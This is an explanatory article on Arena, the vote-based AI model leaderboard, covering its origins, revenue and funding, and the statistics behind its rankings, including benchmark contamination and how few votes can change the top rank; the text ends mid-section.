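# Arena's $100 million in annualized revenue: how a free AI leaderboard became a paid evaluation business

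## What Arena is and where it came from

On 29 June 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models by public vote, announced that it had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It reached that figure within eight months of launching its paid service, according to *$100M in eight months*, a thank-you note to the site's users by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive and one of its three founders.

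Arena runs a free website where anyone can type a request, read answers from two AI models without knowing which models they are, and vote for the better one. Arena uses the votes to give each model a score and rank the models on a leaderboard. The companies that build the models, usually called labs, watch the leaderboard closely. The best known are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Labs are also the main customers for Arena's paid service, so Arena earns much of its money from the companies it ranks.

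### Why AI models are hard to rank

The most common way to compare models is a static benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers or a fixed way of marking. MMLU, for example, has thousands of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval has short programming problems. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), the paper in which Arena's founders and their co-workers described the site, acknowledges that such tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat. Their main drawback is that the questions stay the same.

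Labs train models on enormous amounts of web text, which includes benchmark questions. A model that has trained on a question may repeat an answer it could not have worked out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions get into training data. Labs may accidentally collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, and some developers add test questions on purpose to raise their scores.

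*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly direct way to detect such leaks. The researchers gave each of four base models (models trained only to continue a text) a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some of the models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of this was in the prompt. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched. By that count, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in the original, while a comparable model from DeepSeek reproduced 9%.

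The team then marked every leaked question as wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, the Baidu model fell from 85 points to 69, and from first place among the four to last. This correction is harsh, since a model may well be able to solve a problem that it has also memorized, and its real ability probably lies between the two figures. Still, the models' ranking depends on how leaked questions are treated, and readers can't tell that from the published scores alone.

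Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score about the same and the test can no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks it examined. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the gap's standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. The index is 1 when the top five are level and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. High saturation means an index of at least 0.7, or a gap of at most about 0.6 standard errors.

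The exact count of saturated benchmarks should be treated with some caution. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, the team replaced the number of questions in each test with its square root, so a benchmark with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. This makes the standard errors larger, and fewer benchmarks would probably look saturated under the ordinary formula. The order of the benchmarks, from most to least saturated, stays much the same either way. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help prevent saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

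Even a secret and very difficult test would leave out a lot of what people do with AI. A request for a tactful email or a holiday plan has no answer key. In *Chatbot Arena*, the blog post that launched the site, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) said they asked people to judge mainly because it is very hard to write a program that can grade open-ended answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that benchmark results often overestimate how useful AI systems are in practice, and *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes the same problem in education, healthcare and software engineering.

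### A battle from the user's side

A battle on Arena is a single blind comparison of two models. Suppose a visitor asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Arena picks two models and shows their letters side by side without naming the models. If neither letter is clearly better, the visitor can ask for changes, and the same two models will answer again. In the version of the site that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined, the visitor then had four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad.

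Arena shows the models' names only after the visitor votes. Some are codenames, because labs also use the site to test unreleased models. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026, the visitor can continue the same chat after voting, but Arena draws new models for the next answer.

Most of these rules exist to keep reputation out of the result. Arena's *FAQ* explains that votes from the site's other modes, in which users choose the models, do not affect the ranking. Votes cast after the names are visible do not count either. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or a lab, since a user could otherwise ask a model who made it. They chose comparisons over marks out of ten because thousands of strangers will not agree on what a seven means, but each can say which of two answers they prefer.

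Arena avoids some of the problems with static benchmarks. Users write the questions, so there is no fixed list to leak, although some prompts repeat. In *LMArena*, a profile of the company, Zhang (2025) reported that about 75% of each day's prompts were new as of December 2024. There is also no maximum score for the best models to cluster near, because a statistical model rates them only against one another. However, nobody checks the answers against a key, so a vote records which answer a user preferred, even if that answer is wrong.

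### From Vicuna to a company

Arena began with Vicuna, a chatbot that its makers did not know how to evaluate. LMSYS (Large Model Systems Organization), a research group of students and professors from UC Berkeley and four other universities, released Vicuna in March 2023. The group had made it by further training Meta's LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Training cost around $300, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023).

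To evaluate Vicuna, the group had OpenAI's GPT-4 generate questions, selected 80 of them, and had GPT-4 score the answers out of 10. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. The group called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging math and code.

About four weeks later, on 24 April 2023, they began collecting votes from people instead, through Chatbot Arena. On 3 May Zheng and colleagues published the first leaderboard, with nine open-source models and 4,700 votes. Vicuna, the group's own model, came first. A week later, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) added GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude, and all three ranked above Vicuna. GPT-4 won 82% of its battles against Vicuna, excluding ties. This is modest evidence of fairness, since it suggests that blind voting gave the group's own model little protection.

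Sources differ on who started the project. Zhang credits Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who were both PhD students at Berkeley in 2023. The launch post's six authors include Chiang, who had also worked on Vicuna, and Ion Stoica, but not Angelopoulos. He is named on the 2024 paper that set out the statistics behind the ranking, so he seems to have joined within the first year. His earlier research was on trustworthy AI and machine learning in medicine, while Chiang studied distributed computing in Stoica's laboratory. Stoica, a Berkeley professor, had already co-founded several companies, including the data company Databricks, the best known of them. The investor Lightspeed's page on Arena now lists Angelopoulos as chief executive, Chiang as chief technology officer and Stoica as chairman.

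The site grew quickly for an academic side project, collecting about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models by January 2024. Users could submit images as well as text from June 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. Zhang dates RepoChat Arena, where models answer questions about a user's code, to November 2024 and WebDev Arena to December. In WebDev Arena, the user describes an app, two models each build it, and the user tries both versions in the browser before voting. Search Arena, for models that search the web, followed in March 2025. Arena's *How It Works* now also lists making and editing images and video. The newest addition is a ranking of agents, AI models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as web search and files.

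In September 2024 the project separated from LMSYS, the group that had created it, and moved to its own website under the name LMArena. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) said the move would give the project more independence, while LMSYS continued as an incubator for other research. LMSYS became a non-profit corporation that same month, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), whereas Chatbot Arena later became a for-profit business.

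In April 2025 LMArena's founders announced that they were starting a company. Some of them had just graduated and wanted to keep working on the site, which was buggy and needed rebuilding. Until then it had relied on volunteers, academic funding and sponsors. The founders promised that the leaderboard would never be biased towards or against any provider. They wrote, "We haven't fully worked out the business model," but they already had the AI companies they ranked in mind as customers, and expected them to want neutral evaluation that would help them develop models faster.

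In May 2025 LMArena launched a rebuilt site and raised its first round of outside investment. It called its new name the start of a new chapter, although it had used the name since its move in September 2024. On 16 September 2025 the company introduced its first commercial product, AI Evaluations, which gives paying customers reports on how models perform with the site's users. On 28 January 2026 it shortened its name to Arena, explaining that it had outgrown the "LM", which stood for language models.

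The figures from this period are hard to compare. Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reported a million monthly visitors in April 2025, and Angelopoulos reported more than 10 million in June 2026, a tenfold rise. Votes appear to have grown much faster. Zhang counted over 3.5 million in total as of September 2025, and the June 2026 announcement gives more than 82 million. Voting may have increased that much, or the company may have changed what it counts. Angelopoulos does not define a vote, so the two totals can't safely be treated as one series.

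### How labs use the ranks

A high place on the leaderboard is useful to a lab when it releases a model because the lab did not produce the result itself. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings in their launch announcements. The article gives no examples, but two launches from 2025 show how closely a release can be tied to the site.

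Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image appeared on Arena before its release under the codename "Nano-Banana". Users could try it and vote on its pictures without knowing which company had made it. In August 2025 Arena published a post that identified Nano-Banana as the Google model and invited people to use it. Testing it there gave Google public feedback before the launch and gave Arena a popular new model to offer its visitors.

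The other is Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, the same month Arena became a company. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the site. But according to *Arena (AI platform)*, Arena's users had voted on a different version of Maverick from the one Meta made available to the public, so developers who chose Maverick for its rank would not have been using the version that was ranked. Arena changed its policies in response.

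## What the $100 million figure measures

Arena had no commercial product when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Fourteen months later, it announced $100 million in annualized revenue. According to The Next Web, the money comes from AI Evaluations, Arena's paid service. In his note to users, Angelopoulos called Arena "one of the fastest-growing companies of all time" and wrote that the milestone meant it had built a durable business.

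He published no financial accounts with the note. Most of what outsiders know about the number comes from his wording and from what Arena and its investors have said when raising money.

### From one month to a year

A company annualizes its revenue by multiplying one month's revenue by 12, or one quarter's by 4. The result is also called a run rate. A run rate of $100 million means revenue of about $8.3 million in a month, or $25 million in a quarter.

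Arena has not said which period it used, and the choice can matter a lot for a young company. If one lab paid for an extra $2 million of testing in the month that Arena measured, the run rate would go up by $24 million, even if the lab never placed such an order again. If Arena had measured a whole quarter, the same order would add only $8 million.

Arena had almost certainly not earned $100 million by June. In its press release of 6 January, LMArena (2026) reported that its run rate had passed $30 million in December, or about $2.5 million a month. If revenue grew steadily from there to a run rate of $100 million six months later, it rose about 22% a month. Arena would then have earned about $2.8 million in January, $7.5 million in June, and $29 million over the six months.

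Real growth was probably less even, but the general conclusion does not depend much on its shape. As long as monthly revenue stayed between $2.5 million and $8.3 million, Arena earned between $15 million and $50 million in the half-year. The last months of 2025 add only $4 million to $5 million if revenue rose in a straight line from zero in mid-September to $2.5 million a month at the end of December. So if growth was smooth, the service had brought in about $33 million in total by the time Arena announced the $100 million figure.

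In *Benchmarking and Advancing the Progress of All AI Models*, Senkut, Deng and colleagues at Felicis, a venture capital firm that co-led Arena's January funding round, wrote that Arena was on track to exceed $25 million in revenue by year-end. From the context, that means the end of 2025. They very likely meant a run rate, because Arena could hardly have earned that much by then. The service had been on sale for three and a half months, and even $2.5 million a month from the first day would have produced less than $9 million. If they did mean a run rate, the forecast was right and slightly low.

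Arena reported an "annualized consumption run rate" in January but an annualized revenue run rate in June. Consumption presumably means the value of the evaluations customers used. Companies normally count that value as revenue when customers use the service, so the two measures may well be the same, but Arena has defined neither. If Arena counted free or discounted evaluations at full price in December, its revenue then was lower than the figure it reported and has since grown faster than the two figures suggest.

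### Income that depends on use

The Next Web reported that Arena describes the $100 million as ARR. ARR usually means annual recurring revenue, a measure from the software industry, where many customers pay a fixed fee for a term of a year or more. A software company with $100 million in recurring revenue can expect to collect roughly that much over the next year unless customers cancel. Some companies also use ARR to mean annualized run rate, which is a much weaker guide to next year's revenue.

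In his note to users, Angelopoulos used the term "revenue run rate" and did not mention recurring revenue. He also told the news site TechCrunch that Arena's customers pay for what they use. This income does not recur the way subscription income does, because a customer who uses nothing next month may owe nothing.

According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, customers pay based on the number of battles, votes and prompts in the evaluations they order, and labs tend to order them around the release of a new model. A lab choosing between several versions of a model might buy a lot of testing for a few weeks and then very little until its next model is ready.

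How much this matters for Arena's total depends on how many customers it has. If it had fifty on different schedules, busy and quiet weeks would largely cancel out, but if it had only five, one delayed release could show up in the month's revenue. Sacra thinks the early revenue came from a few large customers because it grew so quickly. Arena hasn't disclosed whether that's true, but the inference seems reasonable from the numbers alone, since monthly revenue on the smooth path above rose by nearly $6 million in half a year, which would take a great many small customers.

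Labs might also do more of this testing themselves. Sacra warns that they could combine their records of how people use their products with AI judges that imitate human preferences. Under a subscription, Arena would have until the end of the contract to win such a lab back, but a customer who pays by use can just order less. Arena may have protected itself with minimum orders, but it has not said so.

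Usage-based pricing can also help Arena. A lab that tests more models spends more without negotiating a new contract, which may explain part of the growth since December. Sacra points to a newer Arena service that could bring in steadier revenue by routing requests from other companies' apps to a suitable model. Those apps would use it every day, not only around a launch. For now, the $100 million shows strong demand over a fairly short period, and it would take several rounds of model releases to show that the business is durable.

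### Dates and counts that do not match

Arena announced the $100 million more than nine months after it launched AI Evaluations, not eight, according to the dates on its blog. Eight months after the launch would be mid-May.

Arena probably passed $100 million in May and announced it some weeks later. Angelopoulos wrote that the company reached that level within eight months, but he didn't give the date. Arena may instead be counting the eight months from a later date, such as its first paid order. Sacra puts the milestone in June, but it may have just used the date of the announcement. If mid-May is right, revenue doubled about every 2.6 months rather than every 3.5, and Arena had earned a few million dollars more by the end of June than the slower rate implies.

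The eight months also leave out the more than two years Arena spent building an audience before it began to charge. In its post introducing the service, LMArena already reported more than 3 million monthly users and 250 million conversations. Most new companies have to find an audience and customers at the same time, so Arena's head start makes the speed of its growth less surprising.

The Next Web reported that users had submitted more than 10 million evaluations, meaning battles, but Arena's own total was 82 million votes. The publication probably mistook the number of monthly visitors for the number of votes. Angelopoulos's note also gives a total of more than 700 million conversations, or roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations.

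Even Arena's own vote counts are hard to reconcile. In September 2025 the company reported over 2 million votes a month, and Senkut and colleagues later reported over 4 million comparisons a month. But when the company announced its January funding round, it said users had cast 50 million votes since the previous round in May 2025, or more than 6 million a month. The monthly figures may cover fewer kinds of task than the total, which includes votes on images, video and web development.

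The conversation counts are more useful because they allow a rough comparison with revenue. The total rose from 250 million in mid-September to 700 million in late June, an average of about 47 million a month. In January the company had already reported more than 60 million a month. So there is little sign that people held many more conversations in the first half of 2026, although monthly visitors doubled from 5 million to 10 million and the revenue run rate more than tripled. These figures are rounded minimums, and Arena may have changed what it counts as a conversation. If the counts are roughly right, most of the revenue growth came from customers buying more evaluation, or paying more for it, rather than from a matching rise in use of the free site.

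### What Arena has not disclosed

Arena is a private company and has not published audited accounts. It has not disclosed its profit margin, how many paying customers it has, or what share of revenue comes from the largest ones. The January press release names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs and businesses it works with. The Information also lists Microsoft as a customer. Both lists are only examples, so Anthropic may be a paying customer even though neither list includes it.

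The missing profit margin matters because the free site is expensive to run. Every battle needs answers from two models, and according to Sacra, Arena pays many providers for access to their models. It also pays for the computers that agents work on and for generating images and video, which cost enough that Arena limits how much each visitor can generate. The Information reported that Arena would spend part of its January funding on computing power to run the models it evaluates for customers.

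Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares Arena to Nielsen, the company that measures television audiences. Arena's users judge models' answers for free, and Arena sells what it learns from them to AI labs. This could keep its cost per vote low, but users expect free use of the best models in return, including for the many conversations that end without a vote.

If users were still holding about 60 million conversations a month in June, Arena's monthly revenue of $8.3 million came to about 14 cents per conversation. In December, when monthly revenue was $2.5 million, it would have been about 4 cents. A short text exchange can cost much less than 14 cents, while a long session with an agent or a few seconds of video can cost more. Arena also has to pay for salaries and research. On these numbers, it could be making a healthy profit or a considerable loss.

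### Three funding rounds

Investors have put $450 million into Arena in three rounds. LMArena announced the first, a $100 million seed round, in May 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led it with UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money. Lightspeed, Laude Ventures, Felicis, Kleiner Perkins and The House Fund also took part. The round valued the company at about $600 million, four months before it had a paid product.

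In January 2026 the company raised $150 million in a Series A, usually the first large funding round after the seed. Felicis and UC Investments led the round, and most of the earlier investors joined. It valued the company at $1.7 billion, nearly three times the seed valuation. The Next Web's "nearly two billion dollars" seems to be the same figure rounded up. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), the company planned to spend the money on research, hiring engineers and running the site.

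The $1.7 billion valuation is post-money, so it includes the $150 million the investors had just put in. If all of that money bought new shares, the investors received about 9% of the company. By the end of June, Arena had raised $250 million and, on the smooth path above, earned about $33 million from its service, so it could have run at a loss for some time.

Arena announced a $200 million Series B on 8 October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), a news item on the investment site HedgeCo, names Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors. The new investors included Salesforce Ventures and Dell Technologies Capital, and Andreessen Horowitz and Felicis invested again.

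Dividing each valuation by the run rate at the time gives a common, if crude, measure of how much investors paid for the revenue.

| Round | Raised | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, May 2025 | $100 million | about $600 million | no commercial product | none |
| Series A, January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | over $30 million | about 57 |
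| Series B, October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million | at most 31 |

The January ratio is also a maximum, because Arena said only that it had passed $30 million. Investors usually pay less for each dollar of revenue as a company grows, since less of its growth is still to come, so the fall from 57 to 31 does not mean that they had lost confidence. By June, revenue growth had lowered the ratio to 17 at the unchanged January valuation, and the October investors may have paid nearly twice that.

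Both ratios would be higher if they used actual revenue instead of the run rate. If Arena's revenue followed the smooth path until June and then stayed at $8.3 million a month, the company would have earned about $60 million in the twelve months before the Series B, and the ratio for October would be about 51. The run rate might still be the better guide to the year ahead for a subscription business, but actual revenue deserves at least as much weight for a company that sells testing by the battle.

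In its October announcement, Arena said only that its annualized revenue had exceeded $100 million, and Forbes Greece (2026) reported the same in a profile of Angelopoulos. If revenue had kept doubling every three and a half months, the run rate would have been around $190 million by then, and the valuation only about 16 times revenue. A company that had nearly doubled its revenue since June would normally advertise it, so the lack of a new figure is weak evidence that growth had slowed. But companies often show investors numbers they don't publish, and Arena may have preferred to repeat a familiar round figure. It does not appear to have published a newer one since.

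## How votes become a ranking

Arena's business depends on labs taking its scores seriously, and most of the calculation behind them is public. In a blog post announcing Arena-Rank, an open-source package, LMArena said the code powered every leaderboard on its site. Arena now uses a separate method for agents. Anyone can run Arena-Rank on the votes the company has published, but these are only a fraction of the total, so outsiders can check the method but can't reproduce today's scores.

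### Drawing the models and filtering the votes

Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every public model usually has the same chance of appearing in a battle. Arena may adjust those chances to protect the leaderboard or improve the user's experience. The April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave the example of drawing new and leading public models more often. The current version drops the example but would still allow the practice. At least one model in each battle must be public, and in at least 20% of battles both must be, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model.

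The site once used a more elaborate rule for choosing pairs of models. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues favored pairs for which one more vote would most reduce uncertainty. The first votes on a pair reduce it far more than later ones, so, other things equal, their formula made a pair with 100 battles about 1,000 times as likely to come up as a pair with 10,000.

Arena discards some of the votes it collects. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, a language model flags conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, and these account for less than 4% of votes. Arena also limits how many votes it keeps on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of the total. Since September 2025 it has excluded people whose votes look arbitrary. Chiang and colleagues had earlier proposed a test for such users, which compares each of their votes with other people's votes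 on the same pair of models and checks whether the whole series is too unlikely to be chance.

Since May 2026 the leaderboards have also included votes from direct chats, in which the user has chosen a single model. Arena converts 10% of these chats into battles between two models drawn at random. Arena found that users in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. It now estimates both biases and removes them from the text, vision, search and document scores.

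A public model joins the leaderboard once it has at least 1,000 votes and its score has settled. If people cast those votes before the model's release, Arena labels the score preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

### From wins to scores

Arena turns the remaining votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors that meet in pairs. Each AI model gets one number, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

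P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half their battles against each other. A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57%, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Only the gaps between scores matter, so someone has to choose a reference point for the scale. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which Arena fixed the score of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points.

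The basic formula doesn't account for ties. In the version Huang and colleagues describe, a tie counts as half a win for each side, so the 57% above includes half of the ties. If 30% of battles are ties, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 42% of battles outright and loses about 28%.

A tie probably doesn't mean that two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of Arena battles in which 30–40% ended in ties. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts and found that ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts, while the gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. They also predicted each battle from the ones before it, and found that ignoring ties when updating the ratings made a Bradley-Terry system about 1% more accurate in relative terms. This small gain might not carry over to Arena, which fits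 all the votes together, whereas their system updated scores after each battle.

To see how the fit works, suppose models A, B and C have fought 100 battles in each pairing. Against B, A won 50, lost 30 and tied 20. A and B each had the same record against C. Counting each tie as half a win for each model makes every result 60 to 40.

The fit finds the scores that make these results most likely by minimizing −Σ[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where p is the formula's prediction for a battle and y is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. If all three scores were equal, the formula would predict 100 wins for A in its 200 battles, but A has 120. The fit therefore raises A and lowers C until each model's predicted total matches its actual total. With the average set at 1,000, A gets 1,047 points, B gets 1,000 and C gets 953, so the ranking is A, B, C.

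| Pair | Actual share of wins | Share predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 57% |
| B against C | 60% | 57% |
| A against C | 60% | 63% |

The scores match the totals but not the results for individual pairs. On its own, a 60% win rate implies a lead of 70 points. If A were 70 points above B and B 70 above C, A should beat C 69% of the time, but it won only 60%. One number per model cannot reproduce all three results, so the fitted scores are a compromise. Leaving out the ties would widen each gap from 47 points to about 60 without changing the order.

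The site first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two players' scores after every game. Arena explains that scores updated after each vote never settle, while scores fitted to all the votes together do, if the models' strengths are stable. But fitted scores do not adapt to change, so if a lab altered a model without renaming it, votes on the old version would continue to affect its score.

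### When some models meet more often

Arena's choice of battles can change the scores even when voters' preferences stay the same. If A and C had fought 1,000 battles instead of 100, with the same 60% result, the fit would give more weight to matching that result, and A's lead over B would fall from 47 points to 37.

To prevent this, Arena weights each battle by the inverse of how often its pairing appears. Each A–C battle would count one tenth as much as an A–B battle, and A's lead would return to 47. Chiang and colleagues described such weights in 2024, and Arena introduced an improved version in July 2025.

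Arena says its scores remain unbiased however it sets the probability of drawing each pair of models. This is reasonable if it means that frequent pairings do not pull the scores towards their own results. But the weights can't make up for a lack of votes. A pair with ten battles counts as much in total as a pair with 1,000, so each of those ten votes has a large effect, and Arena found that the confidence intervals widened when it introduced the new weights. If two models have never faced each other, they can be compared only through opponents they share.

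Pair weights also can't correct for who voted or what they asked. If a model collected most of its votes in a month when visitors mainly wanted help with code, its score will still reflect those requests. A lab whose models appear more often also gets more precise scores and potentially more user data, which matters for whether Arena is neutral.

### Separating style from the rest of the answer

In 2024 some small models ranked surprisingly high, and the site's operators suspected that long, heavily formatted answers were winning votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds terms to the Bradley-Terry fit for each answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its number of headers, bold passages and lists.

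For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. A 40-token answer therefore counts as much longer than a 20-token one, while a 520-token answer counts as only slightly longer than a 500-token one. LMSYS then estimated how much each feature helps an answer win, together with the models' scores. A model's score therefore reflects its strength against an opponent whose answers are similar on these four measures.

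Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. LMSYS normalized the features first. If it divided them by their standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gained the equivalent of 43 points, enough to win 56% of battles against an equally strong model.

Controlling for all four style features lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top model, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first, so style did not explain its rank.

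Style control can also correct too much. Showing the steps of a calculation makes an answer longer and often better, so the adjustment may remove credit the model deserved. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it hoped to run randomized trials. The four features leave out tone and flattery, which could also win votes.

Arena-Rank still includes style terms. Arena uses the same technique to correct for the left-hand position and the shared company in battles that began as direct chats. In August 2025 it made the fit without style terms the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there.

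### Confidence intervals and ranks

A different group of voters would have produced slightly different scores. Arena reports a 95% confidence interval for each score, a range meant to show how much the score could vary by chance. Arena says that until July 2025 it found these ranges by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of battles at random from the old one, fitting the scores again, and repeating this many times. It now gets nearly the same ranges from a formula, with far less computing. Chiang and colleagues had recommended a formula in 2024.

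For the three invented models, the interval is about 29 points either way. Four times as many votes would cut it roughly in half.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,047 | 1,018 to 1,076 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1,000 | 971 to 1,029 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 953 | 924 to 982 | 3 | 2 to 3 |

Arena explains the last two columns in a post on its ranking method. The rank is the model's place in order of score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst place the intervals allow. A model's best place is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst place is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. B could be first, since its interval overlaps A's, or last, since it also overlaps C's.

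Under the rule in the 2024 paper, a model's official rank was its best possible place, so A and B would both have been first and C second. This favored models with few votes, because their wider intervals made a high place easier to reach. The new display is better, as long as readers look at the spread as well as the rank.

The spread matters at the top because scores there are close. On a version of Arena's text leaderboard from November 2026 that excludes ties, two Google models led with 1,550 ± 13 and 1,547 ± 7, and each had a rank spread of 1 to 3. The leader would be expected to win 50.4% of decisive battles against the second model and only 57% against the model in 20th place, which was 49 points behind. A Moonshot model with 2,974 votes ranked 24th, but its spread ran from 9 to 48.

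Rankings based on fewer votes are much less certain. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) shows a leaderboard from December 2025 with 178 models and only 52,096 votes. The Baidu model in first place had 179 votes, and its score had an interval of 47 points either way, so its rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th.

Two models' rank spreads can overlap even when their score intervals don't, so Arena is too loose when it says that overlapping spreads mean a tie. On the November leaderboard, the highest-ranked Google model had a rank spread of 1 to 3, and the Anthropic model in fourth place had one of 3 to 11. Both spreads included third place, but the Google model's score interval started at 1,537 and the Anthropic model's ended at 1,534, so the Google model was ahead by Arena's own intervals.

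The intervals may be too narrow because the usual calculation treats votes as independent, even though one person can vote many times and may have consistent tastes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* notes that Arena's data do not identify voters, so outsiders can't tell how much repeat voting affects the intervals.

### How few votes can change first place

Confidence intervals also don't show whether a result depends on a few unusual votes. Huang and colleagues tested this on 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the votes that most supported the existing order, and refitted the scores to see whether the order changed.

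Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed the leader. GPT-4-1106-preview moved from second to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. In both votes, it had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. An upset like this has a large effect because the formula gives it such a low probability.

The researchers chose those votes with hindsight, so the result is a worst case. When they removed 1% of the votes at random, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. They also tried a ranking based on confidence intervals, in which several models can share first place. It took 29 removals, still only 0.05% of the votes, to change which models were at the top.

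This sensitivity also appears outside AI and online voting. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top-ranked team. MT-bench, a much smaller test with 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was less sensitive. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The Chatbot Arena result most likely occurred because the two leading models were almost equal. It gives little reason to doubt that they were better than the model in 40th place.

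Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi repeated the test on the same votes in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026). With their method, removing five votes or reversing three was enough to change the leader. Putting the lower-ranked model ahead by more than the confidence intervals allow took 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. A lead that exceeds the confidence intervals therefore deserves much more weight than one that doesn't.

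Today's text leaderboard is far larger, with over 5 million votes according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026). That study found that the number of manipulations needed to raise a model's rank grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. If removals scaled the same way, removing two votes out of 57,477 would correspond to removing about 170 out of 5 million.

A new model's rank depends mainly on its own battles, so the total vote count can make that rank look more certain than it is. The November leader had only 3,309 votes and led by three points. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, without pair weights or style terms, removing about 30 of its wins against evenly matched opponents would probably have erased that lead.

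Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that removing every battle involving an influential model could reorder much of the ranking. Arena regularly retires older models, but according to its changelog, their past battles still count towards the other models' scores. Retirement therefore does not cause the loss of data that the researchers simulated, although newer models can no longer be compared directly with the retired ones.

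## What votes capture and what they miss

More votes make an Arena score more precise, but the score still only shows which answers Arena's users preferred. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) quotes the site's organizers as saying, "If a model does well on LMArena, it means that our community likes it!" Labs and their customers usually want to know other things, such as whether a model's answers are correct or whether it would be useful at work.

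### Fresh prompts and real users

Arena's main argument for voting is that the test is always new. Its *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* used a language model to compare the prompts of 355,575 battles by meaning, and found that 75% were new, with no close match on any earlier day. The share fell to 65% when matches from earlier the same day also counted, but rose to 80% once users' repeats of their own prompts were removed. Most of the other duplicates were greetings or well-known trick questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". Less than 1% of prompts appeared in popular benchmarks.

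Labs can't memorize answers to fresh prompts, but they can still learn what Arena's voters like, which Dominguez-Olmedo calls training on the test task. He considers this legitimate as long as every lab can do it with the same data. But it means a model can climb the ranking by suiting these voters better without improving much for anyone else.

Voters' comparisons also seem fairly stable over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* followed 1.26 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. In fourteen pairs that users judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. People became harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. This supports using votes to compare models, but a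 buyer can't tell from a high score whether a model is good enough for a particular job.

### Agreement with other rankings

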